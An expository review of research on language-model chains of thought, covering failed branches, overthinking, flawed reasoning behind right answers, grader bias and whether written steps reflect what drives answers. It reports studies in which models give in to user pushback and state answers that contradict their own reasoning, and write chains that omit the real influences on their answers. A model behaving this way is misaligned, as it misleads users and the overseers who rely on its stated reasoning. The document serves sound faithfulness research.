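Editing the chains gives better evidence about cause. Feng and colleagues took chains that had ended in wrong answers on HARP, 80 by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by GPT-oss-120B. They cut each chain at the end of a failed branch and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated the test with the branch deleted, and again with it replaced by a short summary. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer, which is the average rollout value of the edited prefixes.

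| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.89% | 29.42% | 28.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.72% | 23.75% | 22.57% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.05% | 36.41% | 29.51% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.50% | 27.33% | 25.22% |

Deleting the last failed branch more than doubled DeepSeek-R1's success rate. Here the researchers changed the text the model was working from, so the result supports a causal effect of that text on the answer. Most continuations still failed after the deletion, so the branch was only part of the problem.

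For DeepSeek-R1, summarizing a failed attempt worked almost as well as deleting it, so the full text of the attempt seems to have caused most of the harm. At GPT-oss-120B's first failed branch, however, deletion gained 8.4 points and a summary only 1.5. Even a brief mention of the attempt seems to have kept that model from recovering.

This result may not extend to chains that reached right answers. All the edited chains had reached wrong ones, so the sample favors branches that did lasting damage. In a successful chain, a failed branch may have ruled out a tempting mistake, and deleting it could lower the success rate. Running the same edit on successful chains would test this.

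Deleting a failed branch also means the model doesn't have to recognize it as a dead end. The version that keeps the branch stops at the failed steps. If the model gives up the attempt only after that point, each new continuation has to recognize the dead end by itself. The lower success rate would then partly reflect that difficulty, as well as any influence the failed attempt still has after the model has dropped it. Feng and colleagues favor the lasting influence as the explanation and write that models don't fully "unsee" their mistakes. An experiment could separate the two by comparing deletion with a version that keeps both the branch and the sentence that abandons it.

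Claude 3.7 drew each graph from the whole chain, including its ending, so the way a chain ended may have influenced which steps Claude labeled as failed. The researchers didn't give Claude the true answers, which reduces this risk. They report that the code for every graph compiled, but this doesn't test whether the model had abandoned the steps labeled as failed. Even with perfect labels, the fraction describes a finished chain, so it can't be computed in the same way while the model is still writing.

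### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

Researchers call it overthinking when a model reasons for longer than is useful. Hu and colleagues describe how accuracy often rises as chains get longer, peaks and then falls.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found this pattern by sampling 50 chains for each AIME 2024 problem and sorting each problem's chains into five groups by length. Accuracy was highest in the middle groups for several problems, as it was on average over all problems. On multiplication problems, DeepSeek-R1 was always right with numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong above twelve digits, whatever the length of the chain. Only for numbers in between did accuracy rise and then fall as chains got longer.

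This is consistent with the negative correlations in Feng and colleagues' data. A correlation measures a straight-line trend, so it will be negative if most chains are longer than the best length.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also found that length mattered mainly on questions that the model could sometimes solve. On those questions, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the right chains. But some of this peak comes from the method, which measures every length relative to the mean and spread of the right chains. If a question has only two right chains, for example, both must lie within one standard deviation of their mean, so any chain farther out must be wrong.

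*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* suggests two ways for a chain to become too long. The model may follow a wrong approach until it stops, or it may find the right answer and then reject it after further reasoning. The extra reasoning causes the error only in the second case, since the approach was already wrong in the first, and a correlation between length and accuracy doesn't show which of the two happened.

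Some long chains fail because the model gets stuck in a loop. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, examined 3,298 programming responses that had hit a limit of about 16,000 tokens. In 86.4% of them, the model had looped, writing at least one 30-token sequence 20 times or more. A model that never finishes can't give a right answer, so these loops will make long chains look worse even if ordinary long reasoning does no harm.

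Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They sampled many chains from 25 models and paired short chains with ones at least 1.5 times as long that answered the same question and, according to an LLM judge, followed the same plan. In ordinary samples from one Qwen3 model, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.25, but the link nearly vanished within the matched pairs. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer chains were only half a percentage point less accurate on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

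The number of words seems to matter little once the approach is fixed. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that failed steps predict accuracy better than length does, since chains that follow one plan throughout probably contain fewer abandoned attempts. Wang and Reid also found that extra elaboration and restatement made no difference, but that in several models the longer chain was more likely to be correct when it contained extra checks. This seems to conflict with the lower accuracy of chains with more review. One explanation is that models check more when an attempt is going badly, while checks made when following a settled plan can catch mistakes.

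### How much of a chain is redundant?

A model can also overthink and still answer correctly. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took chains that reached the right answer, cut them short at successive steps, and made the model answer immediately. A chain's redundancy is 1 − *k*/*N*, where *N* is its number of steps and *k* is the first step after which the model answers correctly. For example, a 20-step chain that first yields the right answer after step 4 has a redundancy of 0.8.

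Average redundancy was between 61% and 93% for four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. In six of the eight pairings of model and problem set, the median chain needed only its first step. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, answered from the same partial chains, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. Much of the apparent redundancy therefore depends on what the original model can work out without writing it down.

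The definition counts every check after that point as waste because it covers only chains that ended with the right answer. Checking might correct a wrong answer in another chain, so a fair measure of its value would include the wrong answers it prevents as well as the tokens it uses.

Zhai and colleagues trace overthinking to training that rewards right answers and ignores length. They prove that no finite expected stopping time is optimal under such a reward, and they recommend penalizing length. The result can only hold where more reasoning keeps improving the chance of a right answer. If accuracy peaks and then falls, stopping at the peak maximizes the reward even without a length penalty.

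### Results on code

The link between step count and success is less consistent on programming tasks. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave six reasoning models 100 tasks and asked them to number their steps. On the hard tasks, the rank correlation between step count and success was +0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking but −0.58 for DeepSeek-R1. On the other tasks, the correlations were close to zero for every model.

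The apparently large contrast between the models is uncertain because only 14 of the tasks were hard. Gemini solved four of them and DeepSeek-R1 solved two, so one more success could change either figure considerably. The researchers also compared different tasks rather than several attempts at the same task, so differences in difficulty remain. These chains had about six steps per task and have little in common with the long ones that Feng and colleagues studied.

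Xue and colleagues also changed the number of steps directly. Asking for longer chains on failed tasks helped at some lengths but not others, with no steady trend. Asking for 10% to 30% fewer steps often left the solution intact on standard tasks but rarely did on hard ones. In one case, the shorter chain left out the steps for reading the input file and writing the output, and the program failed. The 21 graduate students who rated the chains found that the most common fault was incompleteness, especially failing to consider unusual inputs.

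### Checking, backtracking and expressing doubt

Reasoning models check and backtrack far more than ordinary models, which makes it tempting to credit these behaviors for their success. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested this on 15,282 responses from 15 small models, some of which also handle images. GPT-4o recorded which of nine behaviors appeared in each response. For each behavior *b*, the researchers computed

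lift(*b*) = *P*(right answer | *b* present) − *P*(right answer | *b* absent).

They also had Qwen3-4B write eight chains for each of 250 mathematics problems and compared the chains for the same problem. The table gives lift in percentage points for text models. The frequencies are ranges over several benchmarks, except the one for confidence calibration, which is for MATH-500. A response is calibrated if its expressed certainty matches the strength of its reasoning.

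| Behavior | Frequency in reasoning models | Frequency in comparison models | Lift, all text models | Lift within a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21–55% | 3–15% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Considering alternatives | 22–52% | 4–18% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expressing uncertainty | 25–85% | 4–28% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors reasoning models show more often aren't the ones that best predict success. This clearly holds for expressing uncertainty and considering alternatives, but self-correction is different. Its lift within a question is more than double its pooled lift and not far below calibration's. The within-question and pooled figures come from different sets of models, but a likely reason for the gap is that models correct themselves more on hard questions, which makes self-correction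 look less useful when all questions are pooled.

Self-correction also matters most when a response contains a fault. Among responses with at least one detected fault, those with self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often. On MATH-500, reasoning models were right in 40.8% of faulty responses, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. But more correction doesn't help on every test. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, ordinary models were right 58.4% of the time and reasoning models 54.1%.

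The result for calibration is harder to interpret because GPT-4o had the true answer when it labeled the responses, as GPT-5 did in Romanou and colleagues' test. The labels may therefore partly reflect whether the answer was right. Of the responses GPT-4o labeled as calibrated, 99.6% had right answers, compared with 20.0% of the others.

Nyandwi and colleagues argue that calibration tracks more than whether the answer is right. GPT-4o judged 95.9% of the text models' sound responses to be calibrated, but only 3.4% of lucky guesses, where the answer was right and the reasoning wrong. This comparison could separate soundness from answer correctness, but GPT-4o labelled both calibration and soundness, and the definitions overlap. A confident response with weak reasoning is uncalibrated by definition, so the gap may show little more than that GPT-4o applied its instructions consistently.

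### What right answers can't show about reasoning

Apart from the human ratings of code and GPT-4o's labels for sound reasoning, these studies judge a feature by whether it goes with right answers. That is a reasonable test for choosing an answer or saving tokens, but it doesn't show that the feature goes with sound reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested small models trained on artificial arithmetic problems and found that 31.6% of their right answers to the hardest problems came with invalid steps. A feature could predict all of those right answers without indicating that the steps were invalid.

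Feng and colleagues also assume that the written chain reflects the model's reasoning, and they leave the question of whether it does to other work. Their edits show that failed branches can affect the answer, but not that the chain records the whole process that produced the answer.

One could test whether the failed-step fraction tracks soundness by collecting several chains that reach the right answer to the same question, having people mark each as sound or flawed without seeing its graph, and comparing the fractions. The fraction might be lower for the sound chains. It might also be higher, since a chain that abandons an illegal step has a higher fraction than one that relies on the step and reaches the right answer by luck.

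## How often do right answers come with flawed reasoning?

Published estimates of how often models use flawed reasoning to reach right answers range from under 4% of right answers to over 80%, so it is hard to say how common this is. Differences in the models and questions explain part of the range, but how each study defines a flaw and who checks for it seem to matter more.

### Physics solutions from three frontier models

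*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models grade reasoning. It uses 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that current systems still often get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, producing 237 chains of thought. The models made the errors in these chains themselves, whereas the experiments in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) use solutions altered to be invalid while keeping the right answer.

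For each chain, reviewers separately recorded whether the final answer was right and which step, if any, first made a false claim about the problem, the physics or the chain's own earlier working. They judged final answers against the official ones, after the researchers had corrected those for 14 of the questions. A false claim counted even if the model later corrected it or never used it. Trying an approach and dropping it didn't count, but a wrong calculation made along the way did. Leaving out a derivation counted only if it led to a false statement.

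These rules measure whether every step is true, which is different from whether the reasoning is sound. A sound chain that makes a false step and later withdraws it still counts as containing an error. A chain that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 counts as error-free even if it shows no working.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

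Of the 154 right answers, 24 (15.6%) came with an error in the reasoning. The 95% interval runs from about 11% to 22%, but the real uncertainty is larger because up to three of the chains come from the same question.

The labels are also uncertain. In a pilot study, six annotators labeled the same 18 chains. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9% of the time on whether the chain contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on exactly which step contained the error. Allowing a difference of one step raised agreement on the step to 64.3%. Annotators disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning.

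For the main study, physicists labeled 174 of the chains, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated the labels for all 237. For the chains that both methods covered, they agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and these decisions determined the labels for 16 of the 24 chains that reached a right answer but contained an error. The reviewers had the correct answers, which may have made them less suspicious of chains that reached those answers.

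### What was wrong in the 24 chains

Most of the errors did not affect the answer. In eight chains, the model made the false claim in an exploratory passage or corrected it before the conclusion. In seven, the false claim was about something the question hadn't asked for. For example, one model misdescribed the phase of a wave when the question asked only for its amplitude.

Seven more chains contained an arithmetic or algebra mistake that didn't change the result. In one, the model put the same wrong factor into two parts of a formula, and the two copies canceled.

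Only two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer. Part of one question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. In the other chain, the model had to count the values below 14 in a physical spectrum. It wrongly assumed that two of them were equal, but the count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

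If a chain is flawed only when its conclusion rests on a false or unsupported step, the 15 chains with repaired or irrelevant errors are sound, and the two that reached the right answer by luck are flawed. The seven with harmless mistakes are debatable, because the written derivation passes through a false step but the error doesn't change the result. Between two and nine of the 154 right answers therefore come from flawed chains, or 1.3% to 5.8%. Counting all 24 chains with errors as flawed would raise the rate to 15.6%, twelve times the lowest figure.

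### Much higher rates from small models

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports that 50% to 69% of right answers from three small models came with flawed reasoning. The models, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, answered school math problems from GSM8K, science questions from ARC, and HotpotQA questions that require combining several facts. The study covers 10,734 reasoning chains, including some from prompts that supplied reference material or told the model to check its work.

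LLM judges scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. The chain's score is the average,

RIS = (1/*n*) × Σ *s*ᵢ,

where *n* is the number of steps and *s*ᵢ is the score of step *i*. Advani calls this the Reasoning Integrity Score and counts a chain as flawed if it falls below 0.8. The paper says that thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 were tested and that 0.8 gave the best balance between catching flaws and raising false alarms, but it doesn't give the rates for the other thresholds.

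Averaging the step scores makes the same mistake count more in a short chain than in a long one. One wrong step in four gives 0.75, so the chain is flawed, but one in five gives exactly 0.8, so it passes. A ten-step chain can pass with two wrong steps even if its conclusion depends on both. A two-step chain fails if one step is only partly flawed.

It is also unclear how the judges assigned the scores. The main text describes three judges who used the scale above and agreed substantially (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.657, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The supplement names different judge models, and its prompt is only a yes-or-no question about whether a step is "fully and correctly supported" by a supplied context. If that prompt produced the scores, a true step would fail whenever the context didn't support it. Agreement among the judges wouldn't rule out this problem, since they could all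 have applied the same unsuitable test.

### Model strength, task and definition

Advani's average over the three models and three tasks is 58.2%, compared with 15.6% in the physics study. *ProcessBench* helps explain the gap because it also includes GSM8K problems, which twelve Qwen and Llama models solved. Human experts found an error in the reasoning behind only 7 of 200 right answers.

| Models and questions | How the study identified flaws | Share of right answers | Change |
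|---|---|---|---|
| Three small models, GSM8K | LLM judges' average below 0.8 | 55.4% | |
| Twelve Qwen and Llama models, GSM8K | Experts found an erroneous step | 3.5% | −51.9 points |
| Three frontier models, physics | Reviewers found a false step | 15.6% | +12.1 points |

The first two rows use the same set of problems, so the task can't explain the 52-point difference. The models differ, but those in *ProcessBench* cover a wide range of sizes, and none had a notably higher error rate than the others. The experts also counted missing justifications that affected a solution's validity, so they weren't especially lenient. Most of the 52 points therefore probably comes from the scoring, meaning both the definition and the judges who applied it. This is more than the whole gap between the small-model study and the physics study.

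The remaining difference, question difficulty, can't explain why the small models had the higher rate of flawed right answers. Harder questions produce more of these answers, and the small models had easier tasks, since the physics questions are much harder than GSM8K. In *ProcessBench*, which used the same labeling rules throughout, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported the same pattern before today's reasoning models existed. About 8% of the right answers that a 62-billion-parameter model gave on MATH had incomplete or incorrect reasoning, but the rate was 30% at the hardest level.

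The effect of model strength is harder to isolate. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several strong models the same 32 questions. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. This suggests models of the same generation can differ a lot. But the researchers chose these questions because a smaller model had only solved them with flawed reasoning, so the figures aren't general rates.

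More accurate models don't always reason more soundly when they are right. Of the three small models, Qwen had the highest rate of flawed reasoning among right answers, although Advani describes it as relatively strong. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) used a model to score the validity of steps and found that this rate fell as accuracy rose, then leveled off near 20%.

Even human annotators can follow nearly opposite rules in different studies. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) allowed annotators to ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, but required them to fail any chain that skipped an essential step. Yeadon and colleagues counted minor errors and excused most omissions. Two such studies may therefore report the same rate of flawed reasoning while counting different chains as flawed.

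### How models reach right answers by flawed routes

Mang and colleagues had four annotators study right answers with flawed reasoning from a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its final answers were right. They sorted the flaws into six types.

| Type of flaw | Count |
|---|---|
| Applying an operation without checking that it is allowed | 34 |
| Getting the right number by coincidence | 22 |
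| Generalizing from a few tested cases | 21 |
| Jumping to a correct result with no derivation ("miracle steps") | 21 |
| Assuming a special case that happens to be the right one | 18 |
| Making an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Canceling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, only by coincidence. Dividing by *x* without first ruling out *x* = 0 is an unchecked operation. Many teachers would take off a mark for the second but still accept the argument, so even a careful human count of flawed solutions mixes serious faults with small ones.

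The miracle steps may come from memory. The researchers made the model answer without writing out any steps and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. The researchers think the model had probably seen some of the answers in training, but 64 guesses is a lot, and a correct one could be a good estimate rather than recall.

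Taking many samples gives a model more chances to be right by luck. On AIME 2024, the 4-billion-parameter model reached the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 58% of the problems, but only 26.7% when attempts also needed acceptable reasoning to count. When Mang and colleagues instead trained the model with rewards based on a grading rubric for each problem, the share solved with acceptable reasoning rose to 62.6%, and miracle steps became 71% less common. Rewarding answers alone therefore seems to have caused much of the original gap between right answers and acceptable reasoning.

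### Right reasoning followed by a wrong answer

Sound reasoning rarely ends in a wrong answer when a model answers a question once. In the physics study, all 83 wrong answers came from chains with at least one false step. *ProcessBench* found a few solutions with a wrong answer but no false step, fewer than 1%, and discarded them.

Models more often give answers that contradict their own reasoning when a user challenges them. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then pushed back eight times without new evidence. Some messages only expressed doubt, such as "Are you sure?", and others suggested a wrong answer. In one case, Qwen3-32B worked through a question about tonsils again, concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, and then told the user it was D.

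For each question the model first got right, the researchers looked at the first time it switched to a wrong answer. In a separate run, they gave Qwen3-32B only the reasoning, without the question or the correct answer, and had it label which option the reasoning had reached. The reasoning still reached the right option in about 50% of these switches with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on, and in 13% to 15% with it off.

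Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a separate reasoning stage creates the mismatch. But most of the rise from 13% to 50% comes from the model switching to wrong answers less often, not from more cases in which its reasoning and answer disagree. On one set of 700 general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-32B switched to a wrong answer on 179 questions with thinking off and on 67 with it on. The reasoning still reached the right option in about 23 of the 179 and about 34 of the 67. Thinking added about 11 mismatches, but it cut the other switches from about 156 to 33.

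These results also cover only the conclusion of the reasoning, not whether each step was true, so a flawed argument for the right option would count as correct. GPT-4o read 100 of the mismatched cases and named the same option as the label in 86, but found no clear conclusion in 13, so some of the reasoning may have been less conclusive than the labels suggest. Having the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning lowered accuracy on both multiple-choice sets. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning often mentioning the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right answer.

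Pushback isn't the only cause. In *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark with questions that include images, researchers read 25 mathematics and statistics questions that a model's standard version answered correctly and its thinking version got wrong. In 18 of them, the thinking version followed a plausible or partly correct path but stopped before giving a complete answer. Because these chains stopped early, they may not have been sound and complete either.

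### How answers sway the grading of reasoning

All these rates depend on graders, and a grader that knows the right answer may judge the answer instead of the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues tested for this by asking eight models to find the first false step in each of the 237 chains, once without the correct answer and then again with it. The second prompt warned that a chain can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

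Knowing the answer helped the judges find errors in chains with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 0.299. There was no evidence that it helped on the 24 chains that had an error but reached the right answer. The share flagged there changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030), though with 24 chains this doesn't establish a loss either. Overall, the average of the share of chains with errors that the judges flagged and the share of error-free chains that they passed rose from 0.637 to 0.796.

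A program that only compared final answers would do even better on the overall measure. It would flag all 83 chains with wrong answers but none of the 24 chains that reached right answers despite errors, so it would catch 77.6% of the 107 chains with errors. It would also pass every error-free chain, so the average of the two rates would be 0.888.

The researchers then kept the chains fixed and changed only the answer they presented as correct. For 82 chains with wrong answers, they told seven of the judges that the chain's own answer was correct. The share of these chains that the judges flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had no answer. For 50 error-free chains, the researchers presented a wrong answer as correct, and the share flagged rose by 58.0 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a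 step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

This is stronger evidence than the comparison between groups of chains, because the reasoning was identical each time. A judge can reasonably be more suspicious of a chain that contradicts a reliable answer, but the result means that the answer can influence even a label that names a particular step. Romanou and colleagues and Nyandwi and colleagues both gave their judges the correct answers, so their ratings could have the same bias.

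### How chains sway the grading of answers

The reasoning shown with an answer can also affect whether a judge accepts the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested LLM judges on whether short factual answers were correct, with and without the reasoning that led to them. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted on 500 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. These figures are recalculated from the paper, which gives the errors as shares of all answers.

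| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, without → with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 23% → 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 17% → 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 18% → 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 12% → 63% |

The stronger judges often used Qwen3-8B's reasoning to catch its mistakes. After reading the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter, but it also rejected 44% of Qwen3-8B's right answers, up from 9%. DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning misled every judge, and Tu and colleagues suggest that it looked plausible and well organized even when the answer was wrong.

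On easy questions, the same tendency can look like better judgment. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of the GSM8K problems correctly. When it judged those answers, seeing the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%. But with the reasoning shown, it accepted 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have given an accuracy of 94%.

The experiment compares having a chain with having none, so it doesn't show that longer chains are more persuasive than shorter ones. The judges also had to reply "certain" or "uncertain" without reasoning first. Judges allowed to reason might be harder to mislead, and some of the rejections may only reflect doubt.

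Another test suggests that the judges are influenced by how smoothly a chain reads. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of Qwen3-8B's chains, including one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Acting as a judge, Qwen3-8B then accepted 61% of the answers, down from 91%, and GPT-4o accepted 18%, down from 49%. Putting the same statements at the end lowered acceptance less, to 86% for Qwen3-8B and 39% for GPT-4o. The answers and the original reasoning hadn't changed, so the judges were penalizing an interruption that didn't affect whether either was correct.

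## Does the model use the steps it writes?

A grader sees only the text of a chain of thought, which may have had little effect on the answer. For example, a model that recalls 16/64 = 1/4 from training would give that answer even without first writing out the division. An internal signal that tracked whether the division was sound would then reflect a property of the text rather than of the computation that produced 1/4.

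Researchers test whether a model uses the steps it writes by changing the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. Using the steps is only part of faithfulness, because a model can rely on a step that misdescribes why it favored an answer.

### Truncation, inserted mistakes and rewording

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) provided early evidence that a model's written steps can omit what influenced its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models prompts whose worked examples favored a particular answer. The models' answers shifted toward it, but their chains of thought gave other reasons and never mentioned the bias.

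*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) looked at ordinary questions instead and changed the chains. It used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains were short, averaging four sentences.

In the truncation test, researchers cut off each chain of thought after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and made the model answer immediately each time. If the answer is the same from the first sentence on, the later sentences didn't affect it. In another test, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, had the model write the rest, and checked whether the answer changed.

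They scored each test by plotting the share of chains that still gave the original answer against the position of the cut or mistake, then measuring the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the change never affected the answer. Here are four of the eight sets.

| Questions | Truncation score | Inserted-mistake score | Accuracy without → with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
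| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

On ARC Easy the model hardly used its chains of thought, probably because it could already answer the questions without them. On LogiQA the chains often changed the model's answer, so it did use them, but they barely improved its accuracy.

On seven of the eight sets, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues suspected that larger models rely less on their chains because they can more often answer without them.

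Two further tests checked whether the chain helps for reasons other than what it says. Replacing the chain with dots did not improve accuracy over answering without a chain, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Having another model reword the start of the chain left accuracy almost unchanged, so the exact wording probably didn't carry a hidden code.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning. If the answer stays the same in the inserted-mistake test, the model may have ignored the mistake or noticed and corrected it. This ambiguity is a bigger problem with today's reasoning models, which often correct themselves.

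### How reasoning models recover from edits

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran the most extensive test of whether reasoning models use the steps they write, in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026). They took 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that all nine models had solved. They cut each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, made one of seven edits, and had the same model continue eight times. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Every original chain had a right answer, so differences in the originals' correctness can't explain the results. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also uses only chains with right answers when it corrupts steps at different positions.

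Most models recovered from nearly all the edits to their reasoning. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B was right 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% after five wrong steps separated by paragraphs of its own reasoning. The accuracy of the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 45.6%. Some of its failures may be unrelated to the edits, because a weak model can solve a problem once and then fail on a second attempt.

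The models often had to write extra text to recover. The table shows how much longer or shorter the chains became, excluding the inserted text. The two smaller models are versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Edit | QwQ-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +8% | +1% | +14% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +10% | +32% |
| Invented mathematical fact | +18% | +15% | +66% |
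| Random characters | +6% | +6% | +111% |
| Opening of an unrelated chain | +35% | +22% | +146% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | +167% | +54% | +665% |
| Paraphrase of the chain so far | −44% | −62% | −37% |

Irrelevant text lengthened the chains more than false mathematics did. Not all the extra length is due to recovering from bad text, since Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote chains about five times as long even after a correct step from another model.

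An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a model ignored a step. After an invented fact about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem. It had processed the false step well enough to reject it, but a test based only on the answer would count the step as unused. Across the models, sentences expressing doubt became more common after most edits and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences.

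This resilience may not extend to harder problems. When Feng and colleagues edited chains that had ended in wrong answers, leaving a failed branch in the text lowered the success rate.

### Same content, different style

Of the edits tested, paraphrasing reduced correct answers most consistently, although it was meant to preserve the meaning. Another model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, rewrote the reasoning up to the point where it was cut off, and the original model then continued it. In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt, compared with 7.6% in the continuations of paraphrased chains. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing removed the hedging that helps a model catch its mistakes, and that the model continued in the more confident style.

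That is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase raised robustness on the logic problems by only 3 points, compared with 20.5 points after the opening of an unrelated chain. GPT-5.1 compared 100 pairs in each subject and judged 7% of the mathematics paraphrases and 8% of the logic ones not equivalent to the originals, so lost content may also account for some of the errors. Lanham and colleagues' four-sentence chains probably expressed little doubt to begin with, which could explain why rewording them did no harm.

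The researchers also checked whether the models' activations differed between edited and unedited chains. For each type of edit, they recorded the running vector at the last token of 600 edited and 600 unedited chains, and trained a probe at each layer to tell the two groups apart. For paraphrases, accuracy on new examples reached 0.996 in later layers, higher than for most other edits.

Von Recum and colleagues take this as a hint that models prefer their own style of reasoning, but the probe shows only that the activations differ. Paraphrases were also easier to detect than the other edits, because they changed the whole text rather than only the last step. Still, the original chains all led to right answers and the paraphrases mostly kept their content, so neither answer correctness nor soundness can explain such high accuracy. A probe trained on sound chains from one model and flawed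 chains from another could score almost perfectly just by detecting which model wrote each chain.

### Scoring the effect of each step

None of these tests gives a separate score to every step. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, developed a True-Thinking Score for this purpose. They change a step slightly by adding or subtracting up to 3 from its numbers, or delete it if it has none. Right after the step, they add the words "The final result is" and record the probability *P* of the answer that the model gave with its full chain. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is

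TTS = ½ (|*P*(step, intact) − *P*(changed step, intact)| + |*P*(step, altered) − *P*(changed step, altered)|),

where "intact" and "altered" describe the earlier steps. The first difference measures whether the model needs the step when everything before it is available. The second measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the earlier steps are unreliable.

Suppose the step is "64 ÷ 16 = 4". With the earlier steps intact, the probability of the answer 1/4 is 0.95, and it falls to 0.90 when the 4 in this step is changed to 5. With the earlier steps altered, the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20. The score is ½ (0.05 + 0.40) = 0.225. It measures how much the step influences the answer, regardless of whether the step is sound. Because the formula ignores the sign of each difference, a step that pushes the model away from its answer can score as high as one that supports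 it.

The paper's 2026 revision covers eleven open-weight models with 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. It calls a step "decorative" if its score is 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B met this definition, as did about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. The other 40% to 70% had a measurable effect, but the cutoff is low. When a 7-billion-parameter model worked on AIME problems, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

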